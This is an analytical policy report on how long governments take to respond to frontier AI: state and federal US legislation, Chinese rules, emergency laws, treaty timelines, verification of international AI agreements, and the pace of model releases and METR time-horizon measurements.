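California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, but it gained its main provisions on frontier developers only in July. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, almost nine months after its introduction and less than three months after it gained those provisions.

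California took much longer to adopt a frontier AI law, 600 days, if the count starts in February 2024, when Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, submit to annual audits and be able to shut them down promptly, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Both chambers passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The law California eventually adopted was weaker than SB 1047. Later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains.

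SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, and Moses notes that a faster start requires an urgency clause passed by a two-thirds vote, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. In September 2026, Newsom used an executive order to ask state agencies for recommendations on mandatory audits and "kill switches" within about two months, which is possible because the recommendations are not binding.

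In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that negotiators removed an audit requirement during that time, under heavy industry influence. The legislature revised the law further in 2026, and it applies from January 2027, more than 18 months after the legislature first passed it.

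Illinois borrowed heavily from both states. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that all three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve the heavier duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Copying existing definitions probably saved Illinois legislators some drafting and argument, but it did not shorten the implementation lag, since large developers need not publish a safety framework or undergo an audit until January 2028.

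### China's two sets of rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was the fastest body in the table. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. It published draft measures for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

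Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, uses this episode as an example of rules quickly becoming obsolete. The first rules were written for a technology that few people outside the field understood, and within days millions of people were using it. On this account, China gained little by regulating early.

China's deep-synthesis rules explicitly covered text generation and question-and-answer dialogue, so they applied to chatbots from the start. They also remained in force, and the 2023 measures refer back to them for the labelling of images and video. After ChatGPT, the regulator needed to add further duties, including ones on training data.

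These are agency rules made under existing cybersecurity and data laws, so their speed is better compared with American rulemaking than with the AI Act. The regulator did not need a legislative vote, and it allowed about a month for public comment on the generative AI draft. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal deployment.

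### The record of the US Congress

A bill in Congress normally goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and many of the bills they approve never reach a vote of the full chamber, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. In the Senate, opponents can usually prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to limit it. The House and Senate must then agree on identical text. If a bill doesn't complete these steps within a two-year Congress, it lapses and its supporters have to introduce it again.

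Bills that almost everyone supports can take quicker routes. The House can "suspend the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes and rules out floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate can skip most of its procedure if no senator objects. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed by both routes in 2025. President Trump signed it on 19 May, four months after it was introduced.

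An earlier version had failed in the previous Congress, however, so 11 months passed between the first bill and the signature. Online platforms then had a year before they had to remove such images on request. This popular and fairly narrow law therefore took 23 months from the first bill to the start of the removal duty.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list last updated in August 2026. Congress has also passed smaller AI provisions, often inside other bills. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI. Several took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and the slowest example in the paper took 664 days.

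That figure is a poor guide to how long Congress would need to regulate frontier developers. The 664-day provision concerns a research fellowship programme at the National Weather Service and mentions AI as a possible research priority. Another example, at 445 days, is a law on AI training for government purchasing staff. Neither faced the kind of opposition that a binding safety law would attract, so neither shows how long overcoming that opposition would take.

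No frontier AI bill had become federal law by early December 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described several bipartisan proposals, none with enough support to advance. House Speaker Mike Johnson said at the time that AI companies could regulate themselves. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, described three major proposals to create a federal regulator for frontier AI, one of them still a discussion draft. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so any bill not passed by then must start again.

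States have filled some of the gap. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that state lawmakers have dropped some of their broader plans after vetoes and now pursue narrower bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn defended the states' role by saying Congress had proven it "cannot legislate on emerging technology" (quoted in the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*).

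### Why enacted laws understate the delay

The durations above come only from laws that passed, so any average of them will be too short. A bill that has been pending for three years has no end date and can't be included in that average, even though it is strong evidence of delay. Statisticians call such cases "censored" and count them as lasting at least as long as they have so far.

Most AI bills fail. State lawmakers introduced nearly 700 in 2024, by Neuillé's count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 AI laws that 14 states enacted from 2023 to 2025. These counts don't yield an exact success rate, because the Forum includes only laws that affect private developers and users of AI. But even if all 27 laws had come from the 2024 bills, only about 4% of them would have passed.

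The same reasoning applies to Congress. It has not yet passed a binding law on frontier models, so its response latency, measured from ChatGPT's release, is already more than four years and still growing.

### How fast legislatures can move in an emergency

Congress has occasionally passed very large laws within weeks.

| Law | Event | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
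| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (the bank rescue) | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
| CARES Act (pandemic relief) | President declares a national emergency, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 |

The length of the response again depends on which event starts the count. The CARES Act became law 67 days after health officials confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020. Counting from the bill's introduction would be even more misleading, because the Senate saved time by putting the relief package into an unrelated House bill on health insurance tax from January 2019. By that measure the CARES Act took 428 days, about as long as the law on AI training for purchasing staff.

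Congress passed the PATRIOT Act and the 2008 bank rescue quickly in large part because officials had already done some of the work. The Justice Department had sought some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers for years before the September 11 attacks. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, Treasury staff wrote an emergency plan for rescuing banks. Party leaders also negotiated much of the text themselves, with little of the usual committee work.

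Visible damage has changed how members of Congress vote. The House rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, the Dow Jones index fell 777 points that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later. In 2020 the Senate approved the CARES Act by 96 votes to 0 while much of the country was shutting down.

These laws also took effect quickly because they mainly gave money or powers to the government. The Treasury made its first investments in banks 25 days after the 2008 law, and small businesses could apply for CARES Act loans within a week. The 2008 law was so broad that the Treasury could switch from its original plan of buying bad assets to buying shares in banks. A law that requires companies to test AI models needs tests, trained staff and someone to check the results, which Congress cannot create in 18 days.

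A similar emergency law on AI is therefore plausible after an obvious disaster. It is much less likely after a milestone, such as a developer's report that its models now do most of its research, because nothing has visibly gone wrong and experts may disagree about what the report means. A legislature that moves fast only after a disaster will be too late with any safeguard that has to be in place beforehand. Officials could still draft the text in advance, as in these episodes, because that does not depend on a disaster.

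Emergency laws can also outlast the emergency. Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, partly because it had passed them so quickly. It briefly extended the deadline and then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

### The case for waiting

Some legal scholars think that legislating too early is a bigger danger than legislating too late. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that statutes are "sticky" because companies reorganise around them and some people come to depend on them for their living, so even laws that work badly survive. The Delaney Clause supports this view, since it stayed in force for decades after scientists had lost faith in it.

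A mistake in one state's law can also spread to other states. Dickinson and Frazier cite a California furniture flammability rule that manufacturers in effect treated as a national standard. The rule brought flame-retardant chemicals into homes, and their possible health effects became clear only later. AI law already shows signs of this pattern, since New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions and developers sell the same models everywhere.

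Legal definitions are a particular weakness. A threshold based on training computation is meant to cover only a few extreme models, but Dickinson and Frazier expect ordinary models to pass it before long. A good definition is hard to write even at the start, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad one burdens fairly harmless models. Early rules may also favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply. An article in Lawfare argues that such companies have less reason to pursue disruptive ideas.

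*Law Proofing the Future* would rather leave most problems to the common law, and so would Dickinson and Frazier. If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier recommend three safeguards. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, a sunrise clause delays it until the government is ready to enforce it, and a required review checks whether the law worked. They doubt that politicians have the patience for any of these. The PATRIOT Act gives another reason for doubt, because it shows that legislators can renew a provision without much evidence that it works.

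The state laws partly address the complaint about thresholds. Because the heavier duties also depend on revenue, they will apply to only a few companies, no matter how many models are trained with more than 10^26 operations. California also requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year, although only the legislature can adopt them.

EU legislators rewrote part of the AI Act in under eight months, before most of the duties for high-risk systems had applied, so a major technology statute is not always hard to change. But the change mostly gave companies more time to comply, which many of them wanted. Tightening a law that had proved too weak would probably meet more resistance.

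A more fundamental objection to waiting is that it does not automatically produce better evidence, since developers hold much of the relevant information and have no general duty to share it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the AI governance research group GovAI, presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. The law requires companies to disclose their practices and lets government bodies check their claims, so legislators can write later rules with better information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when a technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

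This reply works only if the disclosures are reliable. Moses argues that companies consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information in their internal risk reports. Dickinson and Frazier warn that government may collect audits and reports that nobody on its staff can evaluate. Illinois's independent audits address the unreliable reporting more than the lack of staff expertise.

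The two sides also disagree about which mistakes people can undo. Dickinson and Frazier accept that courts are sometimes slow, but prefer that to locking in a bad rule. That is reasonable for defamation by a chatbot, but not for irreversible harm. The case for waiting is therefore strongest against detailed technical requirements, which go out of date quickly and cost a lot to follow, and weakest against reporting duties, which cost less and help show whether stricter rules are needed.

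A legislature that waits for evidence also has to allow time to pass a law and bring it into force once the evidence arrives. In California, SB 53's duties began about six months after the text of its frontier provisions appeared, following a year and a half of argument over what such a law should contain.

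## How long do international agreements take?

A government has little power over AI developers abroad, and opponents of strict national rules often argue that foreign rivals would carry on regardless. An international agreement could address that objection by putting the same duties on both sides, but it has to go through more stages than a national law.

### From agenda to inspections

Governments must first agree to discuss the subject, which can take years because nobody can make them. They then negotiate a text, often by consensus, so one reluctant country can hold up the rest. Governments then sign the text, but signing usually shows only an intention to join. A state takes on the treaty's obligations when it ratifies, and in the United States this first requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Governments that helped negotiate a treaty are more likely to sign it but no more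 likely to ratify it promptly, because ratification depends more on domestic politics.

After a state ratifies a treaty, it may still have to wait for other states to join before the treaty enters into force. Under Article 36 of the UN Watercourses Convention, which deals with rivers that cross borders, the convention enters into force on the ninetieth day after a set number of states have joined. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in May 1997, and it entered into force in August 2014.

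The last stage is working *verification*, which lets each party check that the others are complying. Arms control treaties usually depend on it, because a state that complies while a rival secretly cheats may be worse off than with no treaty.

For a treaty, decision lag runs until governments settle the text. Implementation lag covers everything afterwards, including ratification.

| Agreement | Talks or mandate began | Text settled | Time taken | Entry into force | Time after text |
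|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 31 October 1958; final round 15 July 1963 | 25 July 1963 | 4 years 9 months; final round 10 days | 10 October 1963 | 11 weeks |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 9 months | 1 January 1989 | 15 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 3 September 1992 | About 12 years | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 8 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | 10 September 1996 | 2 years 8 months | Not in force | More than 30 years so far |
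| New START (US and Russian nuclear forces) | May 2009 | 8 April 2010 | 11 months | 5 February 2011 | 10 months |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | December 2011 | 12 December 2015 | 4 years | 4 November 2016 | 11 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | 17 May 2024 | 2 years 1 month | Not in force by end of 2025 | More than 19 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | 20 May 2025 | 3 years 6 months | Not open for signature by end of 2025 | More than 7 months |

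### Why some treaties were quick

The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent years trying to ban underground tests too, but they could not agree on how many inspections each side would allow on its own territory. In July 1963 they finished negotiating the treaty in ten days, partly because they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Each side could detect most tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside the other's borders.

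Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months, but its first limits did not apply until 15 years after two chemists first warned, in 1974, that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. Governments had already signed a framework convention on ozone in 1985, which gave the later talks a forum. The protocol lets its parties tighten some existing limits by "adjustment", without another round of ratification.

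How long a treaty takes to enter into force also depends heavily on how many ratifications it requires. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed three, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors, so any one of them can block it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

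A treaty that takes effect quickly may also require little at first. The Paris Agreement entered into force within a year, but each country chooses its own emissions target, and the first reports under its common transparency rules were not due until the end of 2024. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement without an important annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the benefits of research on them. They agreed not to open the treaty for signature until they had adopted that annex, after which the treaty needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security and lets each government choose how to deal with private companies, so it would not by itself limit frontier AI development.

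### How far these cases mislead

Lists of well-known treaties, like lists of enacted laws, understate the delay because they leave out the failures. In 1995 the world's main disarmament forum agreed to negotiate a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, but no treaty has followed. The table above also contains unusually many treaties that leaders treated as urgent.

Larger samples cover ratification better than the earlier stages. Of 255 treaties opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000, France and Germany each ratified 132 and Russia 82. A state that had not yet ratified had roughly a 2% chance of doing so in each of the first few years, and the chance then gradually fell. At a steady 2% a year, half of those states would still not have ratified after 34 years. But the average includes many states with little reason to join a particular treaty, so it is a poor guide to how quickly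 two powers would ratify a treaty they had just negotiated. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) is the first comprehensive study of ratification delay for disarmament treaties and covers 1976 to 2020.

New START is a closer comparison for a US-China agreement because it needed only two ratifications and included inspections. Inspections could begin in April 2011, 23 months after the talks opened. But the United States and Russia already had decades of experience counting each other's missiles, and no such experience exists for AI.

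Entry into force may also be the wrong endpoint for measuring how long an agreement takes. According to a Democracy Without Borders summary of research on treaty effects, treaties that work do so mainly through socialisation and shared norms, and entry into force has no measurable effect. The test ban fits this account, since North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025 even though the treaty was not in force. According to the same summary, treaties without enforcement mechanisms may not be worth the effort, except in trade and finance. Norms are also a weaker restraint on AI training than on nuclear tests, because a government can hide a training run more easily than an explosion.

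### Faster legal routes

A state can promise to apply a treaty before it enters into force, which is called provisional application. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* notes that a state doing so on its own can stop at any time. Governments applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for 47 years.

An existing treaty can save a lot of time, as it did in Syria in 2013. A sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus on 21 August. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and said it would apply the convention provisionally. The convention already had a trained inspectorate, so inspectors could arrive on 1 October, 41 days after the attack. But investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017, in violation of the convention.

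The UN Security Council can also bind every member state without ratification. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to cut off terrorist funding. It can also agree in advance that lifted sanctions will be reimposed automatically ("snap back"). But the United States and China can each veto such decisions, so this route is quick only when both already agree.

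### What the United States and China have agreed

Political understandings can be much faster than treaties because they create no legal duties and need no ratification. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 that specified the equipment and cable route for a direct teletype link. The link was working by 30 August.

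The current AI talks grew out of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that September. However, officials under President Biden had already met their Chinese counterparts on AI in 2024.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical passages on the results of the September summit from a White House fact sheet and a Chinese government statement. In them, the two governments establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", promise another meeting by or in November, and agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline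 for reporting one or limits what a developer may do.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced less in writing. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*), while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks mentions that agreement (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

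Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but clearer understanding when they met in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

In the six months after the Beijing summit, the two governments produced a forum and a promised channel but nothing binding, so response latency is still increasing. A working channel could shorten detection lag if the side that has the incident chooses to report it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that endorsement by leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. The American officials in charge also change with each administration.

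### How long verification takes to build

A verified limit on frontier AI would need much more than a channel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computation used in training and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are computing, without learning military or commercial secrets.

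Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort, and that a few years might be enough. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years, which is a problem for the understanding that Bessent described.

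Some verification methods need far less preparation than others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three rely on security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough lead times for several methods.

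| Method | Estimated preparation | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit declared data centres and count chips | Feasible now, if governments grant access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Relatively little | Baker and colleagues |
| Registry of who owns AI chips and where they are | Less than 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring devices outside the AI chip | Perhaps several months of focused effort | Harack and colleagues |
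| Secure processor and tamper-proof casing added to existing chips | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New AI chips with stronger built-in security | 2–5 years, including replacement of older chips | Scher and Thiergart |

The estimate of several months is probably too short for a treaty between rivals. It assumes narrow-purpose devices and a concentrated effort. Baker and colleagues point out that precise monitoring might need a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Using one sensor per server rack would be quicker, but the larger margins of error could let a party hide a violation. Each side would also have to make sure the other had not built a secret flaw into the equipment.

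Inspections avoid most of these technical problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as currently deployable, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector can count chips without learning what they are computing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, concluded in August 2026 that an agreement reached now would probably depend on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. More access can make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart also emphasise, but governments are reluctant to grant it.

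Progress in AI also makes verification harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, if a treaty took five years to prepare, inspectors would have to look for training runs 243 times smaller than the ones its drafters had in mind. Developers can also split a run across distant sites, so inspectors might have to watch 20 centres of 5,000 chips each instead of one centre of 100,000.

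Automating AI research would especially weaken the quickest methods. Whistleblowing and interviews work because large projects involve many people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. If AI systems take over most of that work, fewer people will know enough to reveal a violation, although data centres will still need builders and maintenance staff.

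### What governments can build before an agreement

Much of the preparation does not require a treaty in force. In 1959, the US research programme Vela began working on ways to detect nuclear tests, and it launched its first satellites a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force. An international group of seismologists started planning a global monitoring network in 1976, 18 years before formal talks on the comprehensive test ban. A preparatory commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention recruited and trained inspectors during the four years between signature and entry into force, and the inspectors began work within weeks of the convention taking effect.

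AI verification is at a much earlier stage. By some optimistic counts, according to IFP, barely 50 people worldwide work on its technical side. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), presented at a major machine-learning conference, gives a schematic design for a device that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports electrical measurements from an NVIDIA H200 chip, including measurements of training runs that the researchers had hidden inside ordinary use of a model. This laboratory work is useful, but it is far from a system that has withstood a hostile government's attempts to fool it.

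Governments can start several parts of verification on their own. Scher and Thiergart recommend early work on tracking existing chips and the factories that make them, because chips become harder to find once they have spread. They also recommend starting early on tamper-proof hardware and on a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors could rerun samples of declared work. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to secret military equipment, since this would make later inspections harder to accept. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry, shared test hardware, prizes for teams that defeat the safeguards, and a pilot data centre. It also wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly. But governments need the other side's cooperation to build a data centre that both trust, or to agree on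 who may enter it.

Preparing for verification before a treaty is signed can save a lot of time. Suppose that a US-China treaty moved as fast as New START, with 11 months of talks and 10 more months to enter into force, and that its monitoring equipment took three years to prepare. If engineers started only after signature, verification would be ready 47 months after the talks began. If they started when the talks did, it would be ready after 36 months. If they started two years before the talks, the equipment would be ready before the treaty entered into force at 21 months. If the length of AI agents' tasks tripled every year, as in the earlier example, it would grow about 74-fold in 47 months and about 7-fold in 21.

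But preparation cannot replace political agreement. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has more than 300 certified stations and laboratories and detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, but the treaty is still not in force.

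## How fast do frontier models change, in public and inside companies?

The earlier examples assumed that the length of task AI agents can finish triples every year. That is close to the average rate from 2019 to early 2025, but the recent rate is closer to tenfold a year. The leading companies each release a new model about every two months, and their staff use each one before the public does.

### How often new models appear

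The table below lists the main models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released from January 2025 to mid-August 2026, with dates compiled by the research group Epoch AI. It leaves out smaller, cheaper versions, such as OpenAI's "mini" models and Anthropic's Haiku, as well as OpenAI's open-weight models and "Pro" editions. Google's Flash models are normally its smaller line, but the table includes Flash versions 3.5 to 3.7 because Epoch lists no larger model with those numbers. Figures in brackets are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

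| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 (137.6) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 (141.8) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 Feb 2025 (135.6) |
| GPT-4.1, 14 Apr 2025 (137.5) | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 (143.0) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 Mar 2025 (144.6) |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 (147.1) | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 (144.4) | Gemini 2.5 Pro update, 6 May 2025 (143.0) |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 (150.0) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 (146.9) | Gemini 2.5 Pro update, 5 Jun 2025 (145.8) |
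| GPT-5.1, 13 Nov 2025 (149.6) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 (150.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 (153.1) |
| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 (153.3) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 (155.0) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 (154.6) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026 (156.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 Feb 2026 (152.2) | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19 May 2026 (154.4) |
| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 (156.5) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 (155.9) | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 21 Jul 2026 (154.1) |
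| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 (158.7) | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 (157.7) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 Aug 2026 (157.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026 (161.1) | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 (162.5) | |
| | Claude Sonnet 5, 30 Jun 2026 (155.9) | |
| | Claude Opus 5, 24 Jul 2026 (161.6) | |
| Median interval: 49 days | Median interval: 55 days | Median interval: 59 days |

Together the three companies released a main model about every 18 days. OpenAI has kept up a similar pace since August, releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

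The intervals vary widely around the medians. Google's range from 23 to 166 days. Anthropic's median was about 65 days for intervals that ended in 2025 and 24 days for those that ended in 2026, partly because it now sells more lines of models. Between 28 May and 24 July 2026 it released four models from three lines. The median interval between Anthropic models that beat the company's previous best score is 63 days.

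### What a version number hides

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each added 0.1 to the version number, but their scores on Epoch's index changed by different amounts. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 came out four weeks later and scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1, about three months of progress at the recent rate. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1.4 points higher than Opus 4, while Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5.

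Epoch's 90% interval typically extends about two points on either side of a score, so small differences, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent decline between March and May 2025, may be noise. The gains of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are more likely to be real, because their intervals lie entirely above those of the models they replaced.

A law that required new safety tests whenever the version number changed would therefore have treated GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 alike. It would also have let each company decide when the tests were due, since companies choose the version numbers. It is more useful to count how often any developer sets a new record on the index. Developers set 12 records between mid-September 2024 and June 2026, at a median interval of 52 days.

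### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known measure of how much models improve. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which starts by paying skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of the people who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

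> probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

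In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

By November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes these figures to the news site The Information. A 3.6-month doubling time means that task length grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling time.

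This growth has been faster than some informed forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, the length of a working week. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

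### How far to trust the time horizon

The estimates get much less reliable as tasks get longer. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it had few of those left. Its January set also had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR later warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with that set of tasks.

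METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This should help with the upper limit. But timing people on tasks of a week or more is slow and expensive, so the human completion times will probably remain a weak point.

The doubling time is more secure than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the growth rate the same. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate.

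Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2024 could come from models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

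That can't be the whole explanation, because growth has stayed fast above 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and nine months later Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. This implies a doubling time of about 3.7 months, but the estimate rests on only two models with wide margins of error.

A broader objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions, and most have answers that a computer can check. METR compares the AI with somebody new to a project, who takes longer than an experienced colleague. In the November update, METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

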